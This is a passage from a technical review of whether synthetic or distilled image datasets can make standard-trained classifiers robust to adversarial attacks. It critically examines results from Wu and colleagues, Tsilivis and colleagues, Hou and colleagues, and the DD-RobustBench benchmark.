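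6. Continue through all the batches, repeat for a set number of epochs, and return the synthetic images.

Step 5 uses only the sign of the derivative, which is convenient because the derivative includes a factor of the learning rate divided by the batch size and would be very small. The method does not limit how far a synthetic image may drift from its original over many epochs.

The attack in step 4 is weak by current standards. Ten steps of size $\varepsilon/10$ move a pixel to the edge of the $\ell_\infty$ budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. But the attack targets a neural network as it trains, as in adversarial training, whereas adv-KIP attacks a kernel classifier. That may be why the resulting robustness holds up better against AutoAttack, but no experiment has compared the two choices with everything else equal.

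### Results under AutoAttack

Wu and colleagues tested each dataset by using it to fine-tune a ResNet-18 with standard training, then running AutoAttack on the result. Before fine-tuning, the network had 93.23% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They compared their data with the public RFD and with two simple datasets they made by attacking a trained network on every training image and storing the perturbed image with its correct label. The attacked network was naturally trained for one dataset and trained with TRADES for the other.

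The table gives robust accuracy at each budget, in percent. Clean accuracy differed somewhat between the four tests, so the last column gives its range.

| Fine-tuned on | $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | $\ell_2$ 0.25 | $\ell_2$ 0.5 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 6.28 | 0.02 | 9.85 | 0.04 | 93.23 |
| Adversarial examples of a natural network | 48.21 | 17.86 | 47.05 | 21.33 | 80.48 to 84.66 |
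| Adversarial examples of a robust network | 10.51 | 0.21 | 11.68 | 0.39 | 85.83 to 88.70 |
| Public RFD | 36.36 | 14.56 | 48.20 | 21.85 | 77.53 to 85.40 |
| Three-level dataset | 54.74 | 26.79 | 59.52 | 27.35 | 85.10 to 87.19 |

The three-level data gave the highest robust accuracy at every budget. The first row matters too, since it shows that the testing procedure does not produce robustness by itself. Ten runs with different random seeds at 2/255 averaged 54.37%, with a standard deviation of 0.71 points. (The clean accuracy printed beside that figure, 97.29%, must be a misprint, as the network started at 93.23%.)

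The paper's introduction compares 59.52% with the RFD's 48.20% "in the same setting", which is not quite right. Wu and colleagues copied both $\ell_2$ figures for the RFD from the 2019 paper, where Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and attacked it with PGD. Using PGD favours the RFD, because it is often a weaker attack than AutoAttack. When Croce and Hein retested 49 published networks, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by more than 30 points in eight cases. But the two networks also differ in architecture and training, so the eleven-point gap is weak evidence about the datasets.

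The stronger baseline is the set of adversarial examples from a natural network. Making it takes one round of attacks on the training images and no optimisation of the data, yet it reaches 48.21% at 2/255, more than the public RFD and only 6.5 points less than the three-level dataset. A method that needs very little compute therefore provides most of the gain over the original images at this perturbation budget.

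This may work so well because the images contain fragile patterns of a wrong class under the right label. Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse in 2019, labelling such images with the wrong class. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images should make a network rely less on the fragile patterns. An attack on a robust network has to disturb its robust features instead, and probably leaves the photograph's own fragile patterns in place, where the next network can learn to use them. This explanation would account for both rows of the table, but it is untested. Wu and colleagues offer only a two-dimensional drawing of how data from a robust network can lead to a vulnerable one.

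On CIFAR-10, training on the three-level data gave 6 to 12.5 points more robust accuracy than training on the simple set, and 2.5 to 5 points more clean accuracy. On MNIST at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, the gap in robust accuracy was much wider, 52.36% against 19.40%.

Wu and colleagues also tested their method on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes. AutoAttack took too much computation for their main tests there, so they used ten-step PGD and reported a few AutoAttack results in an appendix. With the three-level data, robust accuracy at 2/255 was 25.43% under PGD and 15.71% under AutoAttack. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25, it was 39.55% under PGD and 34.72% under AutoAttack. The drop at 2/255 is nearly two fifths, much smaller than the fall to zero that AutoAttack caused with adv-KIP data. The paper does not break the results down by attack, so it is hard to say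 whether some gradient masking remains.

### Smaller sets, other networks and cost

The synthetic set can be smaller than the original. With 10% of the images, or 5,000 for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.69% at 2/255 and 42.61% at $\ell_2$ 0.25. With 20% it was 43.87% and 45.54%. The full-size set of simple adversarial examples gives higher robust accuracy than either, but there is no simple set of the same size to compare with. The 10% figure also somewhat understates the data needed, because the network being fine-tuned had already learned from the original photographs. A user therefore needs either all of those photographs or a network already trained on them.

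To test transfer between architectures, Wu and colleagues made the data with ResNet-18 and used it to fine-tune ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. They present the results in a chart and describe the transfer as decent. This is an easy test because all three are residual networks. With adv-KIP data, the large differences appeared between a residual network and plainer convolutional ones. Wu and colleagues also varied the starting weights of a single small CNN on MNIST, and the data still improved its robustness.

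The main argument for the method is that it saves time. Learning a robust version of CIFAR-10 took about two hours on one NVIDIA RTX A5000 graphics card, and fine-tuning on the resulting dataset took at most ten minutes. Wu and colleagues say that adversarial training takes more than a day on the same card.

For each batch, the algorithm runs a ten-step attack, updates the classifier and then differentiates through the update, which is more work than a batch of adversarial training with a ten-step attack. If making the dataset is still twelve times faster, most of the speedup presumably comes from making fewer passes over the data. Starting from a trained network is a likely reason why fewer passes are enough. Nobody has reported how robust a classifier would be if adversarial training started from the same network and ran for the same two hours.

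Faster forms of adversarial training also existed by then. *ZeroGrad* (2021) builds on the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and reports 43.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack after 30 epochs. Using one attack step per batch instead of ten removes most of the extra computation. Comparing ten minutes with a day therefore overstates the time a user saves, although ten minutes is still very fast for anyone who receives the dataset ready-made.

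### Fine-tuning and small budgets

Wu and colleagues aim to find a dataset that makes "any classifier naturally trained on the dataset" robust, but they test only classifiers that were trained on ordinary photographs before training on the synthetic images. The algorithm also seems to start from such a network, so the images may suit updates from that point and help a network with random weights less. They could also help a new network more, since it has no fragile patterns to unlearn. Training a ResNet-18 from scratch on the same images would show which is true, but the paper does not include that experiment.

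The budgets are also small. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) calls 8/255 the typical choice and tests at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 to show how accuracy declines. Wu and colleagues stop at 4/255. Their robust accuracy falls from 54.74% at 2/255 to 26.79% at 4/255, even though each budget apparently has its own dataset. It should be much lower at 8/255, but they did not measure it.

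The comparison deliberately leaves out adversarial training. The paper gives two reasons: the benchmark takes a dataset as input, whereas adversarial training produces a classifier, and the goal was a fast method rather than a record-setting one. Neither reason is convincing. A user with a day of computing time has to choose between the two methods, and can do so only by comparing the accuracy each achieves for the computing time it uses.

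Results from other papers give a rough idea of the gap. The ResNet20 that Tsilivis and colleagues trained adversarially, without data augmentation, kept 35.35% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its accuracy at 4/255 can only be higher, so this small network is more robust than the ResNet-18 fine-tuned on three-level data, which kept 26.79% at 4/255. The ResNet20's clean accuracy is lower, at 73.95% compared with 85.55%. Mądry and colleagues' network, which is much larger than a ResNet-18, does better on both measures, with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% at 8/255.

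At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Ilyas and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 70.90%, compared with 27.35% for the model trained on the three-level data. The ResNet-50 was tested with PGD, and AutoAttack would probably lower its figure by a few points, far less than the 43-point gap.

### The conflict over the public RFD

One entry in the table above conflicts with an earlier finding. Wu and colleagues measured 14.56% accuracy for the public RFD under AutoAttack at 4/255. Tsilivis and colleagues trained four networks on the same public data and got between 0.05% and 4.65% with the same attack and budget. Neither paper cites the other, so neither explains the difference.

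The next table gives all the results of Tsilivis and colleagues at reduced budgets, as percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Each cell shows accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ 4/255, then at $\ell_2$ 64/255 (about 0.25).

| Network | Public RFD | New RFD | adv-KIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | 0.09 / 10.42 | 0.02 / 4.91 | 0.02 / 7.48 |
| AlexNet | 1.21 / 8.11 | 0.98 / 5.98 | 4.98 / 19.27 |
| VGG11 | 4.65 / 26.33 | 3.92 / 19.85 | 6.20 / 31.41 |
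| ResNet20 | 0.05 / 7.21 | 0.02 / 4.12 | 0.00 / 0.69 |

Halving the $\ell_\infty$ budget recovered very little accuracy. Networks did better under the $\ell_2$ attack partly because it is much weaker, as is also true at the full budgets. Tsilivis and colleagues describe adv-KIP data as consistently better than their new RFD across several models. This holds for AlexNet and VGG11 under both norms, but not for ResNet20.

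The public RFD, made with a network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, did at least as well as the new dataset on every network, even under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Li and colleagues also got a better result at 4/255 with an $\ell_2$-trained source network (12.37%) than with an $\ell_\infty$-trained one (3.52%).

The procedures that produced the conflicting figures differ in almost every respect. The table compares them with those of Li and colleagues, whose test came closest to reconciling the figures.

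| | Wu and colleagues | Tsilivis and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public RFD | Public RFD | Own version, $\ell_2$-trained source |
| Network | ResNet-18 | Simple CNN, AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet20 | ResNet-18 |
| Starting point | Trained on photographs | Random weights | New network |
| Optimiser | SGD, learning rate 0.01 | Adam, learning rate chosen by search | Learning rate starts at 0.1 and decays |
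| Augmentation | Crops and flips | None | Crops and flips, or none |
| Length | Fine-tuning, at most ten minutes | Up to 2,000 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Clean accuracy | 78.61 | 57.07 to 72.36 | 81.79, or 77.82 without augmentation |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 14.56 | 0.05 to 4.65 | 12.37, or 4.27 without augmentation |

Augmentation is the only one of these differences that anyone has tested separately. When Li and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 without it, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 4.27%, within the range that Tsilivis and colleagues report. Flips alone raised it to 8.45% and crops alone to 12.47%. Adding flips to crops made no further difference, and the result with both is close to the one Wu and colleagues obtained. Augmentation, particularly cropping, therefore probably explains much of the conflict, although Li and colleagues appear to have built their own dataset instead of using the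 public one.

It is unlikely to be the whole explanation. ResNet20, the network in the earlier test most like a ResNet-18, has a similar design but is far smaller, and it kept only 0.05%. The gap between that and 4.27% might come from the size of the network, or from training for up to 2,000 epochs, which gives a network ample time to fit details of individual images. The Adam optimiser may also matter, as may choosing the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy under PGD. None of these explanations has been tested. Overconfidence is a poor candidate because it hides adversarial examples from PGD, whereas AutoAttack found them.

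Starting from a trained network is probably not the main cause either, since Li and colleagues trained a new network and came within about two percentage points of 14.56%. That inference is also indirect, because no paper compares the two starting points on the same data.

The disagreement does not change Wu and colleagues' ranking, because even 14.56% is below what the simple adversarial examples gave. It does make the 26.79% for their own dataset less reliable. If changing the training procedure can move robust accuracy on the RFD by ten points or more, it may do the same on three-level data, which only one team seems to have tested, with one procedure. A useful replication would train several architectures on those images from random weights, with and without crops, and run AutoAttack at 4/255 and 8/255. None appears to have been published as of October 2026.

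## Whether a dataset can make standard training robust in principle

None of the datasets so far gives much robustness under AutoAttack at the usual budgets, but one that does may still be possible. The failures could mean that no suitable dataset exists, that the optimiser fails to find it, or that a dataset works only for the model it was built for. For simple models, existing theory settles fairly well whether a suitable dataset exists, but it covers much less about whether an optimiser can find one or whether it would work for other models.

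### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Wu and colleagues support their three-level method with theorems about a linear classifier. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each example has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p,\\ -y & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad x_i\sim\mathcal N(\mu y,\,1)\quad\text{for } i=2,\dots,d+1 .$$

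The first feature is strong and usually equals the label. The others are Gaussian random numbers whose means lean towards the label by a small amount $\mu$. Standard training chooses weights $w$ that minimise the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x)\big]+\lambda\|w\|_2^2 .$$

With $d=10{,}000$, $\mu=0.04$ and $p=0.975$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.6% of the time. (The paper mistakenly states that one of them is enough for 99% accuracy.) But the sum of all 10,000, multiplied by the label, has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 100, so the sum almost always has the right sign. The strong feature is wrong for one example in forty. The trained classifier therefore relies mainly on the weak features, and its weight on the strong one stays below $\sqrt d=100$ times its weight on each weak one.

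An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.08 can lower the strong feature only from 1 to 0.92, but can lower each weak feature's mean from 0.04 to −0.04. This moves the mean of the weak features' sum from 400 to −400, and the strong feature can add back at most 92, so the classifier is almost always wrong. In general, if $\mu\ge 4/\sqrt d$, $p\le0.975$ and the attacker can change each feature by at least $2\mu$, the best classifier for the original data has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 0.2% robust accuracy.

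The robust dataset keeps $x_1$ and sets every weak feature to the constant 1. A constant doesn't help predict a balanced label, so the penalty drives its weight to zero, while the strong feature keeps a positive weight. The trained classifier then returns the sign of $x_1$. An attacker with a budget below 1 can't change that sign, so clean and robust accuracy on the original data both equal $p$. In the example, replacing the weak features lowers clean accuracy by about 2.5 points and raises robust accuracy from almost zero to 97.5%.

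Wu and colleagues also prove that training on any dataset that minimises the loss under attack puts zero weight on the weak features, if the budget is at least $\mu$ and below 1. With that budget, the attacker can cancel or reverse a weak feature's average contribution, so using the feature only adds noise. They extend the result to weak features with other symmetric distributions.

The theorem's claim that the strong feature keeps a positive weight for every budget in that range needs a correction, because above $2p-1$ (0.95 in the example) the attacked hinge loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. The constant dataset still works at those budgets because standard training on it doesn't depend on the budget.

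So a robust dataset exists in this model, but the model removes most of the practical difficulty. Each feature is a separate input, so the weak ones can be replaced without changing the strong one. In a photograph, however, robust and fragile features are functions of the same pixels. The theorems also describe the best linear classifier for a whole distribution, not one trained on a finite sample.

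Even here, Wu and colleagues call a direct search for the best distribution computationally intractable. They instead derive the form of the best weights and construct a dataset that produces them, so the theorems don't show that their image algorithm would find a robust dataset. The strongest attack also has an exact formula, $\delta=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, so a dataset can't lower the loss by causing a weak attack to miss adversarial examples, as it could in adv-KIP.

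### Storing a robust classifier in the labels

For kernel regression, a short derivation shows that such a dataset exists. Every kernel $k$ has an associated function space that contains all weighted sums of similarities to fixed images, together with the limits of those sums. The space has an inner product for which $g(x)=\langle g,\,k(\cdot,x)\rangle$, so the value of a function at $x$ is its inner product with $k(\cdot,x)$, the function that measures similarity to $x$.

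Suppose that $g$ is a robust classifier in this space. Take training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and label each one with the number $g(x_i)$. With ten classes, do this for each class score. Now split $g$ into two parts,

$$g=g_S+g_\perp ,$$

where $g_S$ is a weighted sum of the functions $k(\cdot,x_i)$ and $g_\perp$ is orthogonal to all of them. Then $g_\perp(x_i)=\langle g_\perp,k(\cdot,x_i)\rangle=0$, so $g_S$ matches the labels on every training image. Kernel regression also returns a weighted sum of the $k(\cdot,x_i)$ that matches the labels, and there is only one such sum when the table of similarities is invertible. The trained classifier $\hat f$ is therefore $g_S$, the projection of $g$ onto the span of the training images. Its error satisfies

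$$|\hat f(x)-g(x)|\;\le\;\|g_\perp\|\,\sqrt{k(x,x)} .$$

Adding training images never increases $\|g_\perp\|$. With a continuous kernel, this norm tends to zero as the images fill the space of possible pictures. The bound holds at every $x$, including attacked images. If $g$ gives the correct class a lead of at least $m$ everywhere within the budget around an image, then once the error of $\hat f$ is below $m/2$ there, no attack within the budget can make $\hat f$ misclassify that image, whether or not the attack uses gradients.

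An example with one-dimensional inputs illustrates the projection. Let $k(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ and let the target be $g(x)=k(x,0)-k(x,2)$, which is positive below 1 and negative above it. With a single training point at 0, labelled $g(0)\approx0.86$, kernel regression returns $0.86\,k(x,0)$, which is positive everywhere, so the classifier never predicts the second class. Adding a second point at 2, labelled $g(2)\approx-0.86$, gives weights of exactly 1 and −1 and recovers $g$. In general, if $g$ is a weighted sum of similarities to $n$ images, kernel regression can recover it from those $n$ images labelled with the values of $g$.

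*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) proves that the function space for fully connected ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers is equivalent to a Sobolev space, a standard space of functions with a certain degree of smoothness. It contains every infinitely smooth function on the unit cube. If the permitted perturbations of images in one class stay a positive distance from those of images in the other, such a function can equal 1 on the first set and −1 on the second. The space then contains a robust classifier, and there is a dataset that approximates it as closely as one likes.

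That function, though, gives the original photographs their usual labels of 1 and −1, so labelling only the photographs would reproduce the original dataset and its fragile classifier. (In one test by Tsilivis and colleagues, kernel regression on the original MNIST images had 98.46% clean accuracy and 0.07% robust accuracy.) The dataset would also need labelled points between the photographs, especially near the edges of their perturbation budgets. A CIFAR-10 image has $2^{3072}$ extreme $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, which is too many to try, so adversarial training searches for the few that currently fool the network.

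A robust classifier whose scores on the photographs vary in informative ways might need fewer extra points, but relabelling the photographs with those scores requires having the classifier first. Relabelling thus moves the difficulty from building the dataset to finding $g$. The RFD also depends on an existing robust model, whereas adv-KIP searches for the data and the classifier together.

The derivation gives only a weak guarantee of transfer between kernels. A second kernel trained on the same data will match the same labels but may take different values between the training points. If $g$ lies in both function spaces and the points are dense enough, both kernels approach $g$, but a small dataset tuned to one kernel won't necessarily make the other robust.

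### Filtering the features of a standard model

A cheap way to find $g$ would be to train a standard model and discard its fragile parts. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tested this with NTK regression. Let $\Theta$ be the table of NTK similarities between the training images $X$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$. They define one feature per eigenvector,

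$$f^{(i)}(x)=\lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i v_i^{\top}Y ,$$

and these features add up exactly to the kernel's prediction. After training time $t$ with learning rate $\eta$, the network has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$ of feature $i$. A feature with an eigenvalue 100 times larger therefore reaches any given fraction 100 times sooner.

For each feature, they measured how accurately it classified images on its own, first on clean images and then under the one-step FGSM attack aimed at that feature. They used all ten MNIST digits, and cars against aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and they looked similar across several fully connected and convolutional kernels. One seemed to capture an image's dominant colour and another its horizontal edges. Many others were accurate on clean images but failed under attack, and these looked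 like noise to a person. Since the robust features have the larger eigenvalues, a wide network learns them before the fragile ones.

Tsilivis and Kempe then ranked the features by robustness and rebuilt the classifier from only the most robust ones. This gave some robustness on cars and aeroplanes, peaking at an intermediate number of features. On MNIST, they found no selection of features that made the classifier both reasonably accurate and robust. They conclude that a standard model's robust features are unlikely to be enough for robustness, and that some data augmentation, such as adversarial training, seems necessary.

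The selections failed even against fairly weak attacks, which is good evidence against filtering, at least for the kernels tested. But it doesn't rule out a robust dataset, because the features depend on the training images and labels. A different dataset would have different eigenvectors and could contain features that no subset of the old ones provides.

### Stopping early and fitting noise

Since the most robust features come first, the length of training ought to matter. Hou and colleagues study this for regression, where the target is a number. The true function is $f^*$, the training labels are $f^*(X_i)$ plus random noise, and the attacker may move a test point $X$ by a Euclidean distance of up to $r$. They measure the expected squared error after the attack,

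$$R_A=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\big|\hat f(x')-f^*(X)\big|^2\Big].$$

With $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions and a true function of smoothness $s$, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than

$$r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)} .$$

The first term remains even with unlimited data, because the true function varies within the attacker's reach. Standard training of a sufficiently wide ReLU network achieves this optimal rate if training stops at time $n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$. The theorem assumes that $s>d/2$, that the true function has a bounded norm, that the noise has light tails, and that the training points cover the unit cube with a density bounded above and away from zero.

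If the network is instead trained until it fits every label, the error is at least a constant times $\log(n r^d)$, provided that the noise is Gaussian, $f^*$ is bounded and $n r^d$ grows without limit. Here $n r^d$ is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. The fitted function passes through all their noisy labels, so the attacker can move the test point to the one with the largest label error. With 10,000 points spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.01, about 200 are in reach, and the largest label error among them is typically around three standard deviations.

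The lower bound already holds at any finite training time beyond $n^{6/d+1}$. Hou and colleagues prove a similar bound for a "spiky" kernel that fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well on clean data, so good clean performance does not guarantee robustness.

Neither theorem applies directly to CIFAR-10. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions makes $r^d$ about $2^{-3072}$, so $n r^d$ is effectively zero. The optimal rate requires more than 1,536 degrees of smoothness, and its constants depend on the dimension, which the theory holds fixed as $n$ grows. The experiments are also small, using artificial data in one and five dimensions and a diabetes dataset with ten variables. In all three, the error under attack first fell during training and then rose.

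The lower bound also differs from the relabelling argument in that it assumes noisy labels. Labels computed from $g$ contain no noise, and because the fitted function is a projection of $g$, its norm never exceeds that of $g$. But mislabelled images could prevent an otherwise robust dataset from producing robust networks, and the same data could give a robust network when training stops early and a fragile one when it continues. Nobody seems to have run AutoAttack on adv-KIP networks at earlier stages of training.

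### From kernels to finite networks

Some of this theory extends to finite networks, though only to very wide ones. Hou and colleagues use a bound on the gap between a trained network and its kernel that holds throughout training and at every point in a bounded region. The gap shrinks with the width $m$ at a rate of $m^{-1/12}\sqrt{\ln m}$, so halving it requires a network more than 4,000 times as wide. The bound applies to networks made of paired halves whose outputs cancel at the start, trained by continuous gradient descent on squared error. The relabelling argument carries over to such networks once the gap is small compared with the margin of $g$.

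Networks of much more practical widths also share the kernel's vulnerability. Tsilivis and Kempe trained two-layer networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units at a small learning rate, and attacked them with perturbations computed from the kernel alone. These attacks needed no access to the trained weights, yet they were about as effective as attacks that used the network's own gradients, and both eventually drove accuracy to 0%. Robustness is harder to transfer than vulnerability, because a single shared adversarial example is enough to fool both models on an image, while a robust kernel protects a network only if the two agree on the label everywhere within the perturbation budget.

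Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked how the kernel of an ordinary network changes during training. In a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed more at first under adversarial training than under standard training, then nearly stopped changing. Its 20 largest eigenvalues also came to hold a larger share of the total weight. When they replaced the network with its linear approximation partway through, which fixes the kernel, adversarial training stagnated. The earlier they did this, the larger the gap between clean and robust accuracy became. Much of the benefit of adversarial training therefore seems to come from learning new features, which a network with a fixed kernel can't do.

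Allen-Zhu and Li make a similar argument in *Feature Purification* (2022). According to Tsilivis and Kempe's summary, they treat a network's weights as its features and show that adversarial training "purifies" them. On this account, two networks with the same architecture and the same original photographs can learn different features if they are trained differently. A robust dataset would have to make standard training produce the purified weights without attacking the network during training.

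Purification doesn't rule out a dataset that makes standard training robust. Wu and colleagues' algorithm adjusts images so that one standard training step resembles an adversarial one, and a dataset might in principle do this for a whole run. That would be harder, because a fixed dataset has to suit every stage of training and every random starting point. None of the theorems above covers this case for a network of ordinary width.

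## How ordinary distilled datasets behave under attack

A synthetic dataset might also make standard training more robust by accident, because distillation could discard some fragile patterns as it shrinks the dataset. Most distillation methods are designed only for clean accuracy, so tests of their datasets give a baseline for methods designed for robustness.

Classifiers based on plain KIP data have almost no adversarial robustness. When Tsilivis and colleagues attacked them with one-step FGSM at the standard budgets, accuracy was 0% on MNIST and at most 2.5% on CIFAR-10. FGSM is a weak attack, so testing a stronger one was unnecessary. The resistance to PGD seen with adv-KIP data must therefore come from the attacks in its objective rather than from kernel distillation.

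### The main families of methods

Most other methods work with finite networks and avoid differentiating through a whole training run by matching something easier to compute.

Gradient matching changes the pixels of synthetic images until the gradient they produce in a network matches the one from real photographs. The basic version is DC (dataset condensation), and DSA adds data augmentation to it.

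Trajectory matching compares longer stretches of training. MTT first trains networks on the real data and saves their weights $\theta^*_t$ along the way. It then starts a new network from one of these checkpoints, trains it for $N$ steps on the synthetic images to get $\hat\theta_{t+N}$, and changes the images to minimise

$$\frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta^*_{t+M}\|_2^2}{\|\theta^*_t-\theta^*_{t+M}\|_2^2}.$$

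The numerator measures how far the new network ends up from a later checkpoint $\theta^*_{t+M}$, and the denominator measures how far the original network moved from the same starting point to that checkpoint. In one CIFAR-10 setting with ten images per class, 30 steps on synthetic images have to reproduce the effect of two full passes over the real images. TESLA is a version of MTT that needs much less memory.

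Distribution matching (DM) passes real and synthetic images through a network and changes the synthetic ones until their average features in each class match those of the real images. It does not use a training trajectory. IDM is an improved version.

SRe2L trains a network on the real data, then adjusts synthetic images until the network assigns them the intended class and its internal statistics resemble those it produced on real photographs. The network then relabels the images with its own class probabilities. Separating these steps makes SRe2L practical for ImageNet-1K, which has more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

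D4M uses a diffusion model to generate images. It clusters the compressed codes of each class's photographs and generates one synthetic image from each cluster's centre.

None of these methods attacks a network while making the images. The later methods GUARD and MAT add a robustness goal to this kind of distillation.

### DD-RobustBench

Wu, Du and colleagues (2024) compared nine such methods in *DD-RobustBench*. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who proposed three-level optimisation.) They distilled CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet to 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50 images per class, trained five networks on each distilled dataset for 1,000 epochs, and attacked the ordinary test images. They also distilled six ten-class subsets of ImageNet with MTT and all of ImageNet-1K with SRe2L.

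The default network was a small convolutional network with three blocks, or four or five for larger images, but SRe2L used a ResNet-18. There were six attacks: FGSM, ten-step PGD, the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, AutoAttack, and two newer variants, VMI-FGSM and Jitter. The budgets were 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, except that AutoAttack ran at 1/255, 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255.

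The benchmark's main measure is the drop rate, the share of clean accuracy that an attack removes:

$$\mathrm{DR}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}\times100\%.$$

A lower drop rate is supposed to mean a more robust model. The table gives some of the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, in percent. The last column shows the result of the formula for the accuracy at 2/255.

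| Training data | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Drop rate at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC, 1 image per class | 29.73 | 23.48 | 18.19 | 10.25 | 38.8 |
| DC, 50 | 55.08 | 30.03 | 13.38 | 1.49 | 75.7 |
| DM, 1 | 26.75 | 21.78 | 17.91 | 11.17 | 33.0 |
| DM, 50 | 63.12 | 38.07 | 18.23 | 2.89 | 71.1 |
| MTT, 1 | 45.74 | 29.25 | 16.41 | 3.88 | 64.1 |
| MTT, 50 | 70.45 | 40.12 | 17.41 | 1.31 | 75.3 |
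| SRe2L, 1 | 13.49 | 8.82 | 5.66 | 3.47 | 58.0 |
| SRe2L, 50 | 63.28 | 35.34 | 14.39 | 1.05 | 77.3 |
| D4M, 1 | 23.39 | 14.75 | 7.88 | 1.93 | 66.3 |
| D4M, 50 | 69.81 | 43.00 | 21.77 | 3.50 | 68.8 |
| All original images | 84.45 | 41.76 | 12.44 | 0.49 | 85.3 |

Wu, Du and colleagues conclude from results like these that distilled datasets generally make models more robust than the originals do, and that robustness declines as the number of images per class grows. They suggest that distillation may introduce "refined knowledge".

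The first claim has some support at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where 43 of the 45 distilled datasets gave higher robust accuracy than the full training set. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, was never more than four points below robust accuracy under PGD, so masked gradients don't explain the result here.

The gain is modest, though. The best of the 45, an IDM dataset with five images per class, reached 25.85% at 2/255. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on ordinary adversarial examples of another network gave a much higher 48.21% at the same budget, though the networks and procedures differ.

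### How a drop rate flatters a weak classifier

A classifier can have a lower drop rate, and so count as more robust, while getting fewer attacked images right. Suppose one classifier's accuracy falls from 20% to 10% under attack and another's falls from 80% to 30%. The first has a drop rate of 50% and the second 62.5%, but the second gets three times as many attacked images right and four times as many unattacked ones.

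In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every image "cat" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images, and no attack can change that, so its drop rate is zero. At 4/255, DC and DM with one image per class are the two best of the 45 datasets, and their robust accuracy is within about one percentage point of this classifier's.

Clean accuracy varies a lot with the size of the distilled set, so Wu, Du and colleagues adopted the drop rate, which partly evens out those differences. The share of correct answers a model keeps is a reasonable thing to measure. But if a model has few correct answers, they may be only the easiest ones, and the drop rate doesn't show whether it kept them for that reason or because it is robust.

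Drop rates can be misleading on TinyImageNet. A network trained on one DC image per class has a clean accuracy of 5.49%, which AutoAttack at 2/255 lowers to 0.52%, about the 0.5% expected from guessing among the 200 classes. The network trained on all the original images falls from 38.77% to 1.74%. The distilled set has the lower drop rate, 90.5% compared with 95.5%, although its network classifies fewer than a third as many attacked images correctly. Only five of the 45 distilled TinyImageNet datasets beat the full training set in robust accuracy at this budget.

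The number of images per class also affects robust accuracy differently from drop rate. On CIFAR-10, the AutoAttack drop rate at 2/255 rises for all nine methods when the distilled set grows from one image per class to 50. Robust accuracy falls for only four of them, DC, DSA, TESLA and DREAM (a method that picks the real images to match by clustering), and rises for the other five. For DM and MTT it hardly changes, while clean accuracy rises by 36 and 25 points. Their drop rates get worse because the larger sets add correct answers that don't survive the attack, which leaves a user no worse off.

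At 4/255, robust accuracy itself falls in eight of the nine cases, possibly because a network trained on ten images in total can learn little beyond coarse cues, such as the dominant colour of each class, which small perturbations barely affect. This would fit Tsilivis and Kempe's finding that the kernel features a wide network learns first tend to be the robust ones, but nobody has tested this explanation on distilled data.

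### From 2/255 to 8/255

Results at 2/255 are a poor guide to results at 8/255, because robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of images whose nearest adversarial example lies beyond that budget. If most of those examples lie between 2/255 and 4/255, a network can look fairly robust at 2/255 and have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255. For example, the linear cat classifier that an attack at 8/255 fooled still answers "cat" at 4/255, where its score falls only from 0.5 to about 0.02.

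Even the ranking of training sets can change with the perturbation budget. With DM, 50 images per class beat one image per class by 16 points at 1/255, but the two are nearly level at 2/255, and one image per class leads by eight points at 4/255. The full CIFAR-10 training set does better than MTT with 50 images per class at 1/255 and worse at 2/255. On ImageNette, an ImageNet subset, the full set also leads the best MTT set at 1/255 (53.4% to 40.4%) and trails it at 2/255 (17.6% to 22.0%).

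At 8/255, accuracy is so low that ranking the datasets means little. The highest accuracy under PGD among all 45 CIFAR-10 datasets is 4.44%, for DM with one image per class, which is below the 10% that always answering "cat" would get. Accuracy under CW is below 0.5% for every dataset with ten or more images per class. Wu, Du and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack at this budget, but it could hardly have changed this conclusion.

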